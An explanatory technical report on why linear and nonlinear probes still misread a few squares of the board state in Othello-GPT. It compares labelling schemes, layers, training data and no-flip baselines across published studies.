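# Remaining errors in the board states read out of Othello-GPT

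## Othello, Othello-GPT and probes

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on lists of moves without giving it a board or the rules. They wanted to know whether a network that only learns to continue sequences memorises surface statistics or builds an internal model of whatever produced the sequences. In Othello, that would be a model of a board with discs on it, which is easy to check. They found that a simple classifier could identify the contents of nearly every square from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction).

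Later, more accurate probes still misclassify a few squares. These errors may offer clues to how the network computes the board state.

This line of work began with the 2022 paper and a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) matched individual neurons to rules about the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that the classifiers for different squares share a common structure. Most recently, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for traces of illegal moves in the activations.

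### The rules, and a game of three moves

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, and Black moves first. A legal move puts a disc of the player's colour on an empty square so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip, meaning they turn over and take the player's colour.

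World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* contains several details that matter for tracking the board. One move can trap discs in several directions at once, and all of them must flip. Only lines through the newly placed disc count, so a disc that becomes trapped because of a flip stays as it is. Discs never move to another square. A player must move if any move would trap a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, after 60 moves at most.

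Li and colleagues letter the rows and number the columns, so C4 lies directly below B4. The four opening moves they list for Black (C5, D6, E3 and F4) are consistent with a starting position that has black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. World Othello uses the mirror image, where Black can open with C4, D3, E6 or F5. The sample game in Lee and colleagues opens with D3, so move lists from different sources are not always interchangeable.

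If Black plays C5 from the first of these set-ups, the white disc on D5 flips because it is now between black discs on C5 and E5. White answers with C4, which flips the black disc on D4 because it is between C4 and the white disc on E4. Black then plays D3, and D4 flips back to black because it is between D3 and D5.

| Move | Disc that flips | D4 | D5 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | black | white | white | black |
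| Black C5 | D5 | black | black | white | black |
| White C4 | D4 | white | black | white | black |
| Black D3 | D4 | black | black | white | black |

D4 has flipped twice and is back to black. D5 has flipped once and has changed sides. In general, a disc shows its first colour if it has flipped an even number of times, and the opposite colour if it has flipped an odd number of times. Writing black as +1 and white as −1:

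colour now = first colour × (−1)ⁿ

where n is the number of flips so far. Suppose a procedure counts the flips of D4 but misses the one that White's C4 caused. It arrives at n = 1 and returns white, which is wrong. If it misses both flips, it arrives at n = 0 and returns black, which happens to be right. One missed flip gives the wrong colour and two missed flips cancel, so a correct colour is no proof that the count behind it was correct.

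A procedure can also determine a disc's colour without counting, by finding the last move that placed or flipped it, since the disc always has the colour of whoever made that move. This procedure would get D4 right even after missing White's C4, provided it detected Black's D3. The two procedures agree on every board when they work properly, but they fail in different places.

### The network and its training

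Othello-GPT is a transformer with the same design as the GPT language models. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence by passing information between positions in it. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, the parts that pass this information, and it represents each position with 512 numbers. Cao and colleagues put its size at 25.3 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

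The network's input is a list of moves. Li and colleagues used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The four centre squares are full from the start, so they need no tokens. The game above enters the network as the sequence C5, C4, D3. These tokens don't encode that C4 and D4 are neighbours or which player made each move, so the network has to learn both from the data.

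Players usually alternate, so the order of the moves shows who played each one, but a forfeited turn breaks the alternation. Descriptions differ on whether the input marks these passes. Nanda's 2023 post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, which preceded the joint paper, lists a sixty-first token for a pass. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which tested the released network on 1,000 new games, reports that the input does not mark passes.

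After each move, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next move more probable. The network reads at most 59 moves because there is no move to predict after the sixtieth.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games for training and about 3.8 million more for validation. The moves are legal but follow no strategy. They describe sampling uniformly from the endpoints of the game tree, while Nanda and Garg both describe choosing each move uniformly at random from the legal ones. These distributions differ, because sampling endpoints uniformly would favour moves that leave more possible continuations. Garg's test games choose uniformly among legal moves.

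Because the moves are chosen at random, the network can't predict which legal move comes next. The best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal moves and give the illegal ones none. To do that reliably, it needs to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, which depends on the colours of the discs on the board. Training therefore encourages the network to work out the board state, even though it is not shown the board. Its top choice is illegal in only about one in 10,000 positions.

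Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games between human players, who were trying to win. They collected about 140,000 of these games from two online archives and used 80% for training, well under a hundredth of the number used to train the random-game version. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others showing that the championship version, unlike the random-game one, can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Nanda and colleagues, Garg, and Cao and colleagues all study the random-game version, and the name Othello-GPT on its own refers to that version.

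### The residual stream

For each move in the list, the network keeps a running vector of 512 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a learned vector that stands for the move itself. Each of the eight transformer blocks then reads the vector and adds something to it:

x₀ = embedding of the move

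xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier moves. The block's MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Each block only adds to the stream, so information stays there unless a later block cancels it. "Layer n" means xₙ, the stream after the n-th block, and layer 0 is the embedding. Some papers count the blocks from zero, so their number for the same vector is one lower.

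Each position in this network attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at the third position of the sample game therefore depends only on the moves C5, C4 and D3, and the network uses it to predict the fourth move. If the network has computed the board state after three moves, that vector is the natural place to look for it.

Eight blocks may not be enough to compute the board. Nanda points out that a programmer would update the board after each move. A transformer cannot loop like that, because it has a fixed number of blocks, far fewer than the moves in a long game, and has to compute the boards for all positions in parallel. A single move can also flip discs several squares away, and the same disc can flip repeatedly along different lines.

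### Probes

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on another network's activations without changing that network. To build one for Othello-GPT, they run many games through the network and save the residual stream at some layer. They pair each saved vector with the true board at that point, which an ordinary Othello program computes. They train the probe to predict the board from the vector, then test it on games that were not in its training data.

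A linear probe for one square multiplies the vector by a 3×512 matrix W, which yields a score for each of the three possible contents of the square. A standard function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W x)

The probe's answer is the most probable of the three. Each row of W amounts to a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the score measures how far the vector points that way. Covering the whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions, or 98,304 weights. A nonlinear probe inserts one hidden layer of simple units, called ReLUs, that pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero:

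p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

The extra layer lets the probe combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot, which makes it more flexible and harder to interpret. In the extreme case, as Nanda notes, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. A linear probe is much less able to do this. When a linear probe fails, though, the network may still hold the right answer in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

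### Absolute and relative labels

The probe also needs a set of labels to predict, and the choice of labels mattered more than expected. Li and colleagues used black, white and empty. These labels are absolute, meaning that a disc keeps its label until it flips. Linear probes trained on them got more than a fifth of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes did far better, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

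Nanda and colleagues kept the network but changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme, and Lee and colleagues call the two kinds of disc "current" and "opponent". The label "theirs" means the same as "yours".

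In the sample game, the disc on E5 never flips, so its absolute label is always "black". Its relative label changes with every move, from "mine" at the start, when Black is about to play, to "theirs", then "mine", then "theirs". D4 flips twice, yet its relative label is "theirs" after each of the three moves. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who has just moved, so its relative label for the next player is always "theirs".

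Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's absolute colour, with black as +1, is then m × p. If the network stores m and p as separate directions, a linear probe cannot recover the absolute colour, because no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes were doing so. He also thinks the relative scheme is more natural for this network, because it predicts moves for both sides and swapping every colour on the board turns Black's legal moves into White's.

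The two schemes give the same information if you know whose turn it is. But if the network represented the wrong player as being to move, for example after an unmarked pass, it could get every disc's relative label wrong while still representing the colours correctly.

### What counts as a remaining error

A remaining error is a square that a good probe at a good layer still misclassifies. The probe must be good because a poorly trained one makes mistakes of its own, and the layer must be good because the network may not have finished computing the board state at an early layer. Even a probe with 99% accuracy per square misclassifies an average of 0.64 squares on a 64-square board, or about two squares for every three positions.

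These errors are unusually informative because the right answer is never in doubt. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a game of this kind by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and an update rule U that turns one board and a move into the next board. If Bₖ is the board after move k, and mₖ is that move, then

Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁)

and the list of moves fixes every board in the game. Unmarked passes do not spoil this, since a player forfeits a turn exactly when no legal move exists, and a program can check that.

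The moves in a game of Othello fully determine the board, so a perfect reader of the moves would get every square right. Any wrong square must therefore come from the network or the probe, not from missing information. Most things that researchers probe for have no such known maximum accuracy. Garg compares Othello with probes that predict a city's location from a language model's activations. A city's name does not by itself determine its location, so nobody can say how accurate a perfect reader of the name would be.

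The errors also fall into two types. A probe can be wrong about whether a square is occupied, or about the colour of the disc on it. Flips matter only for the colour, because outside the centre a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the list. For every colour error, a program can list who first placed the disc, which later moves flipped it, along which lines, and how long ago. If a probe read D4 as white after the three moves above, the record would show a disc that started black, flipped along column 4 when White played C4, and flipped back along row D on the last move. One might suspect that the network had represented White's flip but not yet Black's. A single case cannot confirm that, but a program can produce the same record for every wrong square in thousands of games.

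## Training a probe and measuring its accuracy

A probe's accuracy depends on the labels, the type of probe, the layer it reads, the training data, and which moves count towards the score. At their best layers, published probes of Othello-GPT range from about 75% to 99.6% accuracy, and most of that spread comes from the labels.

### Labels

Linear probes trained on absolute labels (black, white or empty) do badly at every layer. Li and colleagues got their lowest error, 20.4%, at layer 3.

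How good that figure is depends on how much of the board is empty. After k moves, 60 − k squares are empty, so over the 59 positions that the network reads, an average of 30 squares out of 64, or 47%, are empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would therefore get about 53% of squares wrong. (Li and colleagues give the error rate of this constant guess as 52.95% in their text and 47% in a footnote, but the second figure matches its accuracy.) A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would get about 26.5% wrong. A linear probe on an untrained network with random weights does about that well, with 26.7% error at layer 1. The trained network's 20.4% is only a modest improvement. If all the mistakes are about colour, the probe gets roughly six discs in ten right.

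With relative labels (mine, theirs or empty), the same kind of probe reaches 99.6% in the tests by Nanda and colleagues.

Nanda came across the reason while looking at single neurons. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. He then kept the absolute labels but trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions for "black rather than white" were almost exact opposites.

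Two moves of the sample game show the problem. As before, m is +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and p is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The discs on E5 and E4 don't flip during these two moves.

| Position | p | Disc | m | Colour (m × p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Black's C5 | −1 | E5, black | −1 | +1 |
| After Black's C5 | −1 | E4, white | +1 | −1 |
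| After White's C4 | +1 | E5, black | +1 | +1 |
| After White's C4 | +1 | E4, white | −1 | −1 |

If the network stores m, the stored value for each disc changes sign between the two positions while the disc's colour stays the same. Suppose a linear probe can read both m and p, and decides between black and white with the score

s = a·m + b·p + c

where a positive score means black. Over many games, a single square will hold either colour on either player's turn, so the probe has to satisfy four conditions:

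- black disc, White to move: −a − b + c > 0
- black disc, Black to move: a + b + c > 0
- white disc, White to move: a − b + c < 0
- white disc, Black to move: −a + b + c < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four. Some weights get three of the four cases right, but training doesn't find them when the cases are equally common. Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, and here the penalty is lowest when a, b and c are all zero. The probe then gives both answers a probability of one half. Real games are less symmetrical, so a linear probe can do somewhat better on them.

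Relative labels remove the difficulty because the score can simply be m.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can get round this problem with its hidden layer of ReLU units. In the idealised case above, two of them are enough to recover the absolute colour:

m × p = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1

When m and p have the same sign, one of the units gives 2 and the result is +1. When the signs differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. Real activations are less regular, and Li and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy rose as they added hidden units.

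Nonlinear probes trained with absolute labels reached an error of 1.7%. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network never got below 25.4%, so the probe's hidden layer alone does not explain the low error. The lowest error was 9.4% on the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games.

A hidden layer seems to add nothing to a probe's accuracy when the labels are relative. Garg trained both kinds of probe on the same positions and got 98.6% accuracy from the linear one and 98.5% from the nonlinear one. With absolute labels, his linear probe reached 74.5% and his nonlinear probe 89.2%. A linear probe with relative labels is therefore the natural choice for studying remaining errors, because it is more accurate than the nonlinear probes of absolute colour and less able to compute the board itself.

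### The layer

Accuracy generally rises through the network and levels off towards the end, except for linear probes with absolute labels, whose accuracy hardly changes after layer 1. The table lists the percentage of squares read correctly, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

| Layer | Li and colleagues: absolute, linear | Li and colleagues: absolute, nonlinear | Nanda and colleagues: absolute, linear | Nanda and colleagues: absolute, nonlinear | Nanda and colleagues: relative, linear (as printed) |
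|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | – | – | – |

The entries in the last column are probably shifted up by one row. Layer 0 is the embedding, which contains the latest move and its place in the list but nothing about earlier moves, so a probe cannot read 90.9% of the board from it. Nanda and colleagues report that the embedding separates empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time. A probe that correctly picks one of three contents for a square is also right about whether the square is empty, so its accuracy on the same vector should not exceed 76.8%. Their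 two absolute-label columns start at 62% and 63%, which is plausible for an embedding, and their nonlinear column agrees closely with Li and colleagues at layer 1.

The most likely explanation is that the relative-label figures begin after the first transformer block. In that case, 90.9% belongs to layer 1 and the best figure, 99.6%, belongs to layer 7. This is an inference from the published numbers, and checking the authors' code could confirm or refute it.

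A later result fits the corrected numbering. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports 99.4% accuracy from a probe at the end of "layer 5". Its layers run from 0 to 7, so this is layer 6 in the numbering used here, where the correction also places the table's 99.4%. A probe could also plausibly reach 90.9% after a single block. Hazineh and Zhang trained a series of smaller Othello models and found linearly encoded board information even in one with one layer and one attention head.

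If the correction is right, layers 6, 7 and 8 give accuracies of 99.4%, 99.6% and 99.5%, so any of them would serve for studying remaining errors. Researchers have chosen different layers. Garg used a separate set of games to choose the layer and selected layer 6 for relative labels. Lee and colleagues report their main results from layer 7. Cao and colleagues read the stream "after layer 5", which is layer 5 or 6 in this report's numbering, depending on where their count starts.

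The correction would also show a difference at the end of the network, between layers 7 and 8, where the nonlinear probe's accuracy on absolute colours drops from 98.3% to 95.4% while accuracy on relative labels barely changes. One speculative explanation is that the last block preserves the relative board but makes it harder to read whose turn it is, which would lower accuracy only on absolute colours.

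### Training data

A linear probe has only 1,536 weights per square, so it doesn't need millions of games. Nanda used four million for his 2023 post and remarked that far fewer would do. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million available, but their probes converged after about 100,000 training samples. They trained until the loss on 512 validation games stopped improving, then tested on 1,000 other games. The probe in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* was trained on 50,000 games and reached its 99.4% on 10,000 test games. *MetaOthello*, which probes models trained for that paper, used 100,000 sequences and held back a fifth of them for validation.

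Garg used far less training data. He took eight random positions from each of 1,000 games and split them by game, which left about 4,700 training positions per square. That is only about three positions per weight, and positions from the same game resemble each other. His probe's accuracy of 98.6% means 3.5 times as many errors as an accuracy of 99.6%. The 95% interval for his figure runs from 98.1% to 99.0%, so chance variation in the test games is unlikely to explain the gap. Garg treats his accuracies as lower bounds because he trained on fewer positions than earlier researchers. A better-trained probe may correctly read most of the squares that his misreads, in which case those misreadings are not remaining errors.

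The way researchers split the data can also affect the measured accuracy. Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and square contents at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. Unless they also kept each game on one side of the split, the training set could contain one position and the validation set a nearly identical one from a move later. This could inflate the accuracy of a flexible probe trained on little data. The effect is probably small for a linear probe trained on a large data set, but splitting by game, as Garg does, avoids it.

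### Which moves count

Nanda's post reports near-perfect accuracy, but only for the middle of the game, measured on 50 positions from each of 100 games. He left the first five and last five moves out of both training and scoring because the network behaved oddly there. For example, the residual stream vector is about 20 times as long at the first move as at any other. He points out that excluding these moves made his task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues set. Accuracy falls late in the game, so leaving out the end raises the average.

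Forfeited turns also cause a problem because the published definitions of "mine" differ. Nanda and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, assign the labels by odd and even moves, as if the players always alternated. Garg assigns them by whose turn it actually is. After a single pass, the two rules give opposite labels to every disc until someone passes again. If the labels followed strict alternation while the network followed the real turn, a perfect reading of a board with 40 discs would count as 40 errors. At 99.6% accuracy this can't happen often, since 40 errors on 0.64% of boards would account for every error. But errors from the labelling rule would be easy to mistake for failures of the network, especially if they were concentrated at one stage of the game.

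Nanda and colleagues' table of accuracies lists 34% to 37% for a control, a linear probe on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would score higher, and Li and colleagues' linear probes on an untrained network scored 71% to 73%. The row may therefore list error rates instead. A 37% error rate at layer 0 would mean 63% accuracy, in line with the other probes of the embedding.

### Probes that share parameters across squares

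An ordinary linear probe learns a separate classifier for each of the 64 squares. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues tested a probe with parts that all the squares share. They based it on tensor product representations, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for recording in a vector which item fills which role. In Othello, the squares are the roles and their three possible contents are the items.

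The probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three contents, and one linear map M that serves the whole board. M turns the residual stream into a small matrix B, and the probe scores content c on square s by combining B with the two vectors:

B = M(x)

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe's prediction for that square is the content with the highest score. In the version that Lee and colleagues study most closely, each r has 52 numbers and each f has 2, so B is a 52×2 matrix.

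This probe reaches 99% accuracy, the same as their linear probes, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A linear probe could make much of the same saving. Adding the same number to all three of a square's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so each square needs only two directions. A linear probe with two directions per square would have 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights, and the structured probe is only 14% smaller.

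Lee and colleagues also tested whether any compression of the linear probe would work as well as the structured probe. They approximated the linear probe's weights with a matrix of lower rank, meaning one built from fewer independent directions. At rank 80, which takes about as many parameters as the structured probe, accuracy fell to 85%. It returned to 99% at rank 120, which takes 50% more parameters than the structured probe. This is evidence that the shared structure is real, though the comparison favours the structured probe. Lee and colleagues trained that probe to read boards, whereas they chose the low-rank matrix to match the linear probe's weights as closely as possible. A rank-80 probe trained directly on boards might score more than 85%.

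The vectors for the squares provide separate evidence because they reflect the board's layout. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors. That figure fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, so the statistics of Othello boards and the design of the probe account for only part of the pattern.

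The structured probe has not improved accuracy so far, but it may be useful for guessing which errors occur together. If neighbouring squares have related directions in the residual stream, a disturbance that pushes one square towards the wrong answer may push its neighbours too. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and they do not claim that the network itself builds its board this way.

### From accuracy to wrong squares

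Per-square accuracy understates the differences between probes. A probe with per-square accuracy a gets an average of 64 × (1 − a) squares wrong per board. The exact-board rate is the share of positions in which the probe gets all 64 squares right. If errors on different squares were independent, this rate would be a⁶⁴.

| Probe | Accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Exact-board rate if errors were independent |
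|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: relative, linear | 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% |
| *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*: relative, linear | 99.4% | 0.38 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues: relative, linear or structured | 99% | 0.64 | 53% |
| Garg: relative, linear | 98.6% | 0.90 | 41% |
| Li and colleagues: absolute, nonlinear | 98.3% | 1.09 | 33% |
| Li and colleagues: absolute, linear | 79.6% | 13.1 | about 1 in 2 million |

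An error rate of 0.4% is about one wrong square in every four boards. The rate is higher on occupied squares, at about 0.75%, because nearly half of all squares are empty and probes seldom misread those.

The exact-board rates in the table are rough, because errors on the same board are probably not independent. One move can flip several discs along a line, and if the network failed to represent the move's effect, all of those discs would be wrong together. If it represented the wrong player as next to move, every disc would be wrong. Some boards are also harder than others. If accuracy per square were 99.9% on half of all boards and 99.3% on the other half, the average would still be 99.6%, but the exact-board rate would rise slightly, to 79%.

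When errors are concentrated on fewer boards, more boards have none. With an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board, the exact-board rate would be 74% if no board had more than one error, and 91% if every board with errors had exactly three. The 77% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the lowest possible value, and the true rate could be well above it. At 1.7% error, the possible range is even wider, from no exact boards to 98% of them. To find the real rate, researchers have to count the boards on which the probe gets every square right.

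## How much of the board can be guessed without tracking flips

A probe could get most squares right even if the network did not track flips, because nearly half of all squares are empty and many discs still show their original colour. In the sample game, leaving every disc in its first colour would give 63 of 64 squares correct (98.4%) after three moves. Only D5 would be wrong, since D4 has flipped twice and is black again.

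Guessing the board without tracking flips becomes less accurate as flips accumulate, but it never becomes useless. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the accuracy that simpler information would give.

### Simple guesses

The crudest guess is "empty" for every square, which is right 47% of the time. Li and colleagues report an error rate of 52.95% for this guess, slightly lower than the 53.1% that full-length games would produce, perhaps because some games end early and never reach the fullest boards.

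Nanda and colleagues made a better guess by using the most common content of each square at each move number in 60,000 training games. This guess was right 61.8% of the time. Probes of the embedding score about the same with absolute labels.

A third baseline is a probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues' probes of such a network classified 71% to 75% of squares correctly, about the score expected from knowing which squares were occupied and guessing each disc's colour at random. An untrained network may therefore preserve which squares have been played but very little about colour.

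That makes it a lenient baseline. The list of moves also shows who placed each disc, and using that information doesn't require knowing about flips.

### Garg's three summaries

Garg measured how far such information goes. He wrote three summaries of the move list, each containing the one before it, and none of them simulates a flip:

- The first contains only the move number and the position of the square.
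- The second adds whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move.
- The third adds whether anyone has ever played the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

The third summary gives the no-flip baseline. It describes the board as it would look if discs never turned over, but it also includes each disc's age. A classifier can therefore go slightly beyond guessing first colours by learning how often discs of each age have changed sides.

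Garg used all 64 squares from each of the 8,000 positions he had used for his probes, or 512,000 rows. He fitted the classifiers on 60% of the games, chose between them on another 20% and ran the final test on the remaining 20%. The candidates included gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together), a small neural network and a linear classifier. The table lists the accuracy of the classifier he selected for each summary, alongside the simpler baselines.

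| Basis of the guess | All squares | Occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 47% | 0% |
| Most common content (Nanda and colleagues) | 61.8% | – |
| First summary: move number and square | 62% | 39–40% |
| Second summary: adds the last four moves | 66% | 47% |
| Untrained network, linear probe (Li and colleagues) | 71–73% | – |
| Third summary: adds who placed each disc and when | 80–81% | 64–65% |

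Where a row gives a range for one of Garg's summaries, the lower figure is for absolute labels and the higher one is for relative labels. His first summary contains the same information as Nanda and colleagues' most-common-content guess, and the two accuracies agree. The first summary's accuracy on occupied squares is below the 50% expected from randomly guessing one of the two colours, because the classifier often calls an occupied square empty.

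The third summary removes that kind of mistake. Garg's positions include the sixtieth move, so about 46% of their squares are empty and 54% are occupied. Getting every empty square and 65% of the discs right gives 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.65 = 0.81, which matches his overall figure. Nearly all of the baseline's errors are therefore discs given the wrong colour.

### The share that a probe recovers

To put a probe's accuracy on this scale, Garg divides its gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. In Othello the moves determine the board, so the highest possible accuracy is 1:

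recovered share = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The share is 0 if the probe only matches the baseline's accuracy and 1 if it makes no errors. For the linear probe with relative labels, the rounded figures give (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93. Garg reports 92%.

| Garg's probe | Accuracy | Share above first summary | Share above second summary | Share above no-flip baseline |
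|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute labels, linear | 74.5% | 33% | 24% | −30% |
| Absolute labels, nonlinear | 89.2% | 72% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative labels, linear | 98.6% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Relative labels, nonlinear | 98.5% | 96% | 95% | 92% |

The linear probe with absolute labels does fairly well when measured against the first summary, but against the third it does worse than a classifier that has no access to the network. Garg also ran a version in which every classifier was linear, including the baselines, and the shares were −7% for absolute labels and 93% for relative ones.

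He then gave a linear probe both the third summary and the network's activations. With absolute labels, adding the activations did not improve accuracy, which went from 76.8% to 76.7%. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.9%, so the activations must contain much information about the effects of flips in a form that a linear probe can use.

That 98.9% is also slightly higher than the 98.6% from the activations alone, though the confidence intervals overlap. A few of the probe's errors may therefore be about facts that can be read directly from the move list.

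Garg also treats his probes' recovered shares as lower bounds, because the probes had little training data. The lack of data probably lowered the share most for the nonlinear probe with absolute labels. Li and colleagues' version of that probe reached 98.3% accuracy, which would be a share of about 91% against Garg's baseline, compared with 45% for Garg's own probe. The 91% is only a rough figure because the games and splits differ, but the gap suggests that the 45% mostly reflects Garg's small training set. Even with more data, Li and colleagues' linear probe reached at most 79.6% accuracy, which is no better than the baseline.

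The other caveat, which Garg notes, is that a baseline that approximated flips would score higher and so lower every share. Such a baseline might count how many later moves landed in line with a disc. A share of 92% means disc placement alone can't explain the probe's accuracy, but a network that used good rules of thumb for flips could also score well above the baseline that ignores them.

### Why empty squares carry few errors

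Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its token has appeared in the move list. Li and colleagues point out that this makes occupancy a linear function of the input, so they did not probe for it separately.

Nanda and colleagues traced how the network computes it. When an attention head in the first block attends to an earlier move m, it adds a vector to the current position's residual stream:

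played(m) = embedding of m × V × O

The head uses the matrices V and O to read from one position and write to another. This vector and the probe's direction for "this square is empty" had an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 playable squares (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). In effect, the heads send information about each move to later positions, which pushes the stream there away from "empty" for that square.

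They also checked this on real activations from 4,569 partial games. In games containing the move A4, they replaced it with another move that kept the sequence legal, and measured how each head's output changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Each head's effect depended on who had played A4, because some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The first attention layer can therefore pass on both which squares are full and who placed each disc, which is most of the information in Garg's third summary.

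After this attention step and before the block's MLP, the probe separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy, up from 76.8% at the embedding. The remaining 1.1% error must shrink in later layers, since the best relative-label probe gets only 0.4% of squares wrong, including mistakes about colour.

Wong (2025) trained a smaller replica, an eight-layer network, on 6×6 Othello and fitted separate probes for occupancy and colour, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly. The occupancy probe was 99.99% accurate by the attention step of the second block. The colour probe, scored only on occupied squares, reached 99.1% in the sixth block, an error rate about 90 times as high. The ratio may differ on the full board, but it would have to be much lower for occupancy errors to make up much of the total.

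Researchers have discounted easy squares in chess too. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), leaving out blank squares and the initial board state lowered a linear probe's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.99 to 0.98, roughly doubling its distance from a perfect score.

### The error rate per disc

Discs occupy 53.1% of the squares on average, so

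overall error = 0.531 × (error on discs) + 0.469 × (error on empty squares)

The earlier estimate of 0.75% per disc is 0.4 / 0.531, which assumes the probe makes no mistakes on empty squares. If it misreads one empty square in a thousand, the error rate per disc falls to 0.66%, so the estimate is not very sensitive to this assumption.

The 0.4% comes from Nanda and colleagues' best probe. Cao and colleagues recently measured slightly lower accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at layers 6, 7 and 8 on 1,000 held-out games. Layer 7 is also the most accurate in the corrected version of Nanda and colleagues' table. By the same arithmetic, Cao and colleagues' probes misread about 1.0% to 1.1% of discs. A reasonable estimate of the remaining errors is therefore about one disc in a hundred, compared with 35 in a hundred for the no-flip baseline.

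Leaving out the empty squares barely changes the recovered share. This share equals one minus the ratio of the probe's errors to the baseline's. When neither makes mistakes on empty squares, counting errors per disc instead of per square raises both by almost the same factor. For Nanda and colleagues' probe, the share is 98% both with empty squares (1 − 0.4/19) and without them (1 − 0.75/35).

### A table of errors

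Averages like these do not show which discs the probe misreads. To find those discs, an analyst should build a table with one row for each square at each position. A thousand full-length games give 1,000 × 59 × 64 = 3.8 million rows, and an error rate of 0.4% would make about 15,000 of them errors.

These rows describe the sample game after Black's D3, with White to move. The predictions are invented, with one error on D4.

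| Move number | Square | True label | Predicted label | Past flips | Moves since last flip | Flipped this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | D4 | theirs | mine | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | D5 | theirs | theirs | 1 | 2 | no |
| 3 | E4 | mine | mine | 0 | – | no |
| 3 | D3 | theirs | theirs | 0 | – | no |
| 3 | A1 | empty | empty | 0 | – | no |

A column for the disc's first colour would help the analyst see whether a wrong reading matches the no-flip baseline's guess. A game number is also necessary, because errors from the same game are not independent. Garg calculates his confidence intervals by resampling whole games, and the same method would work here.

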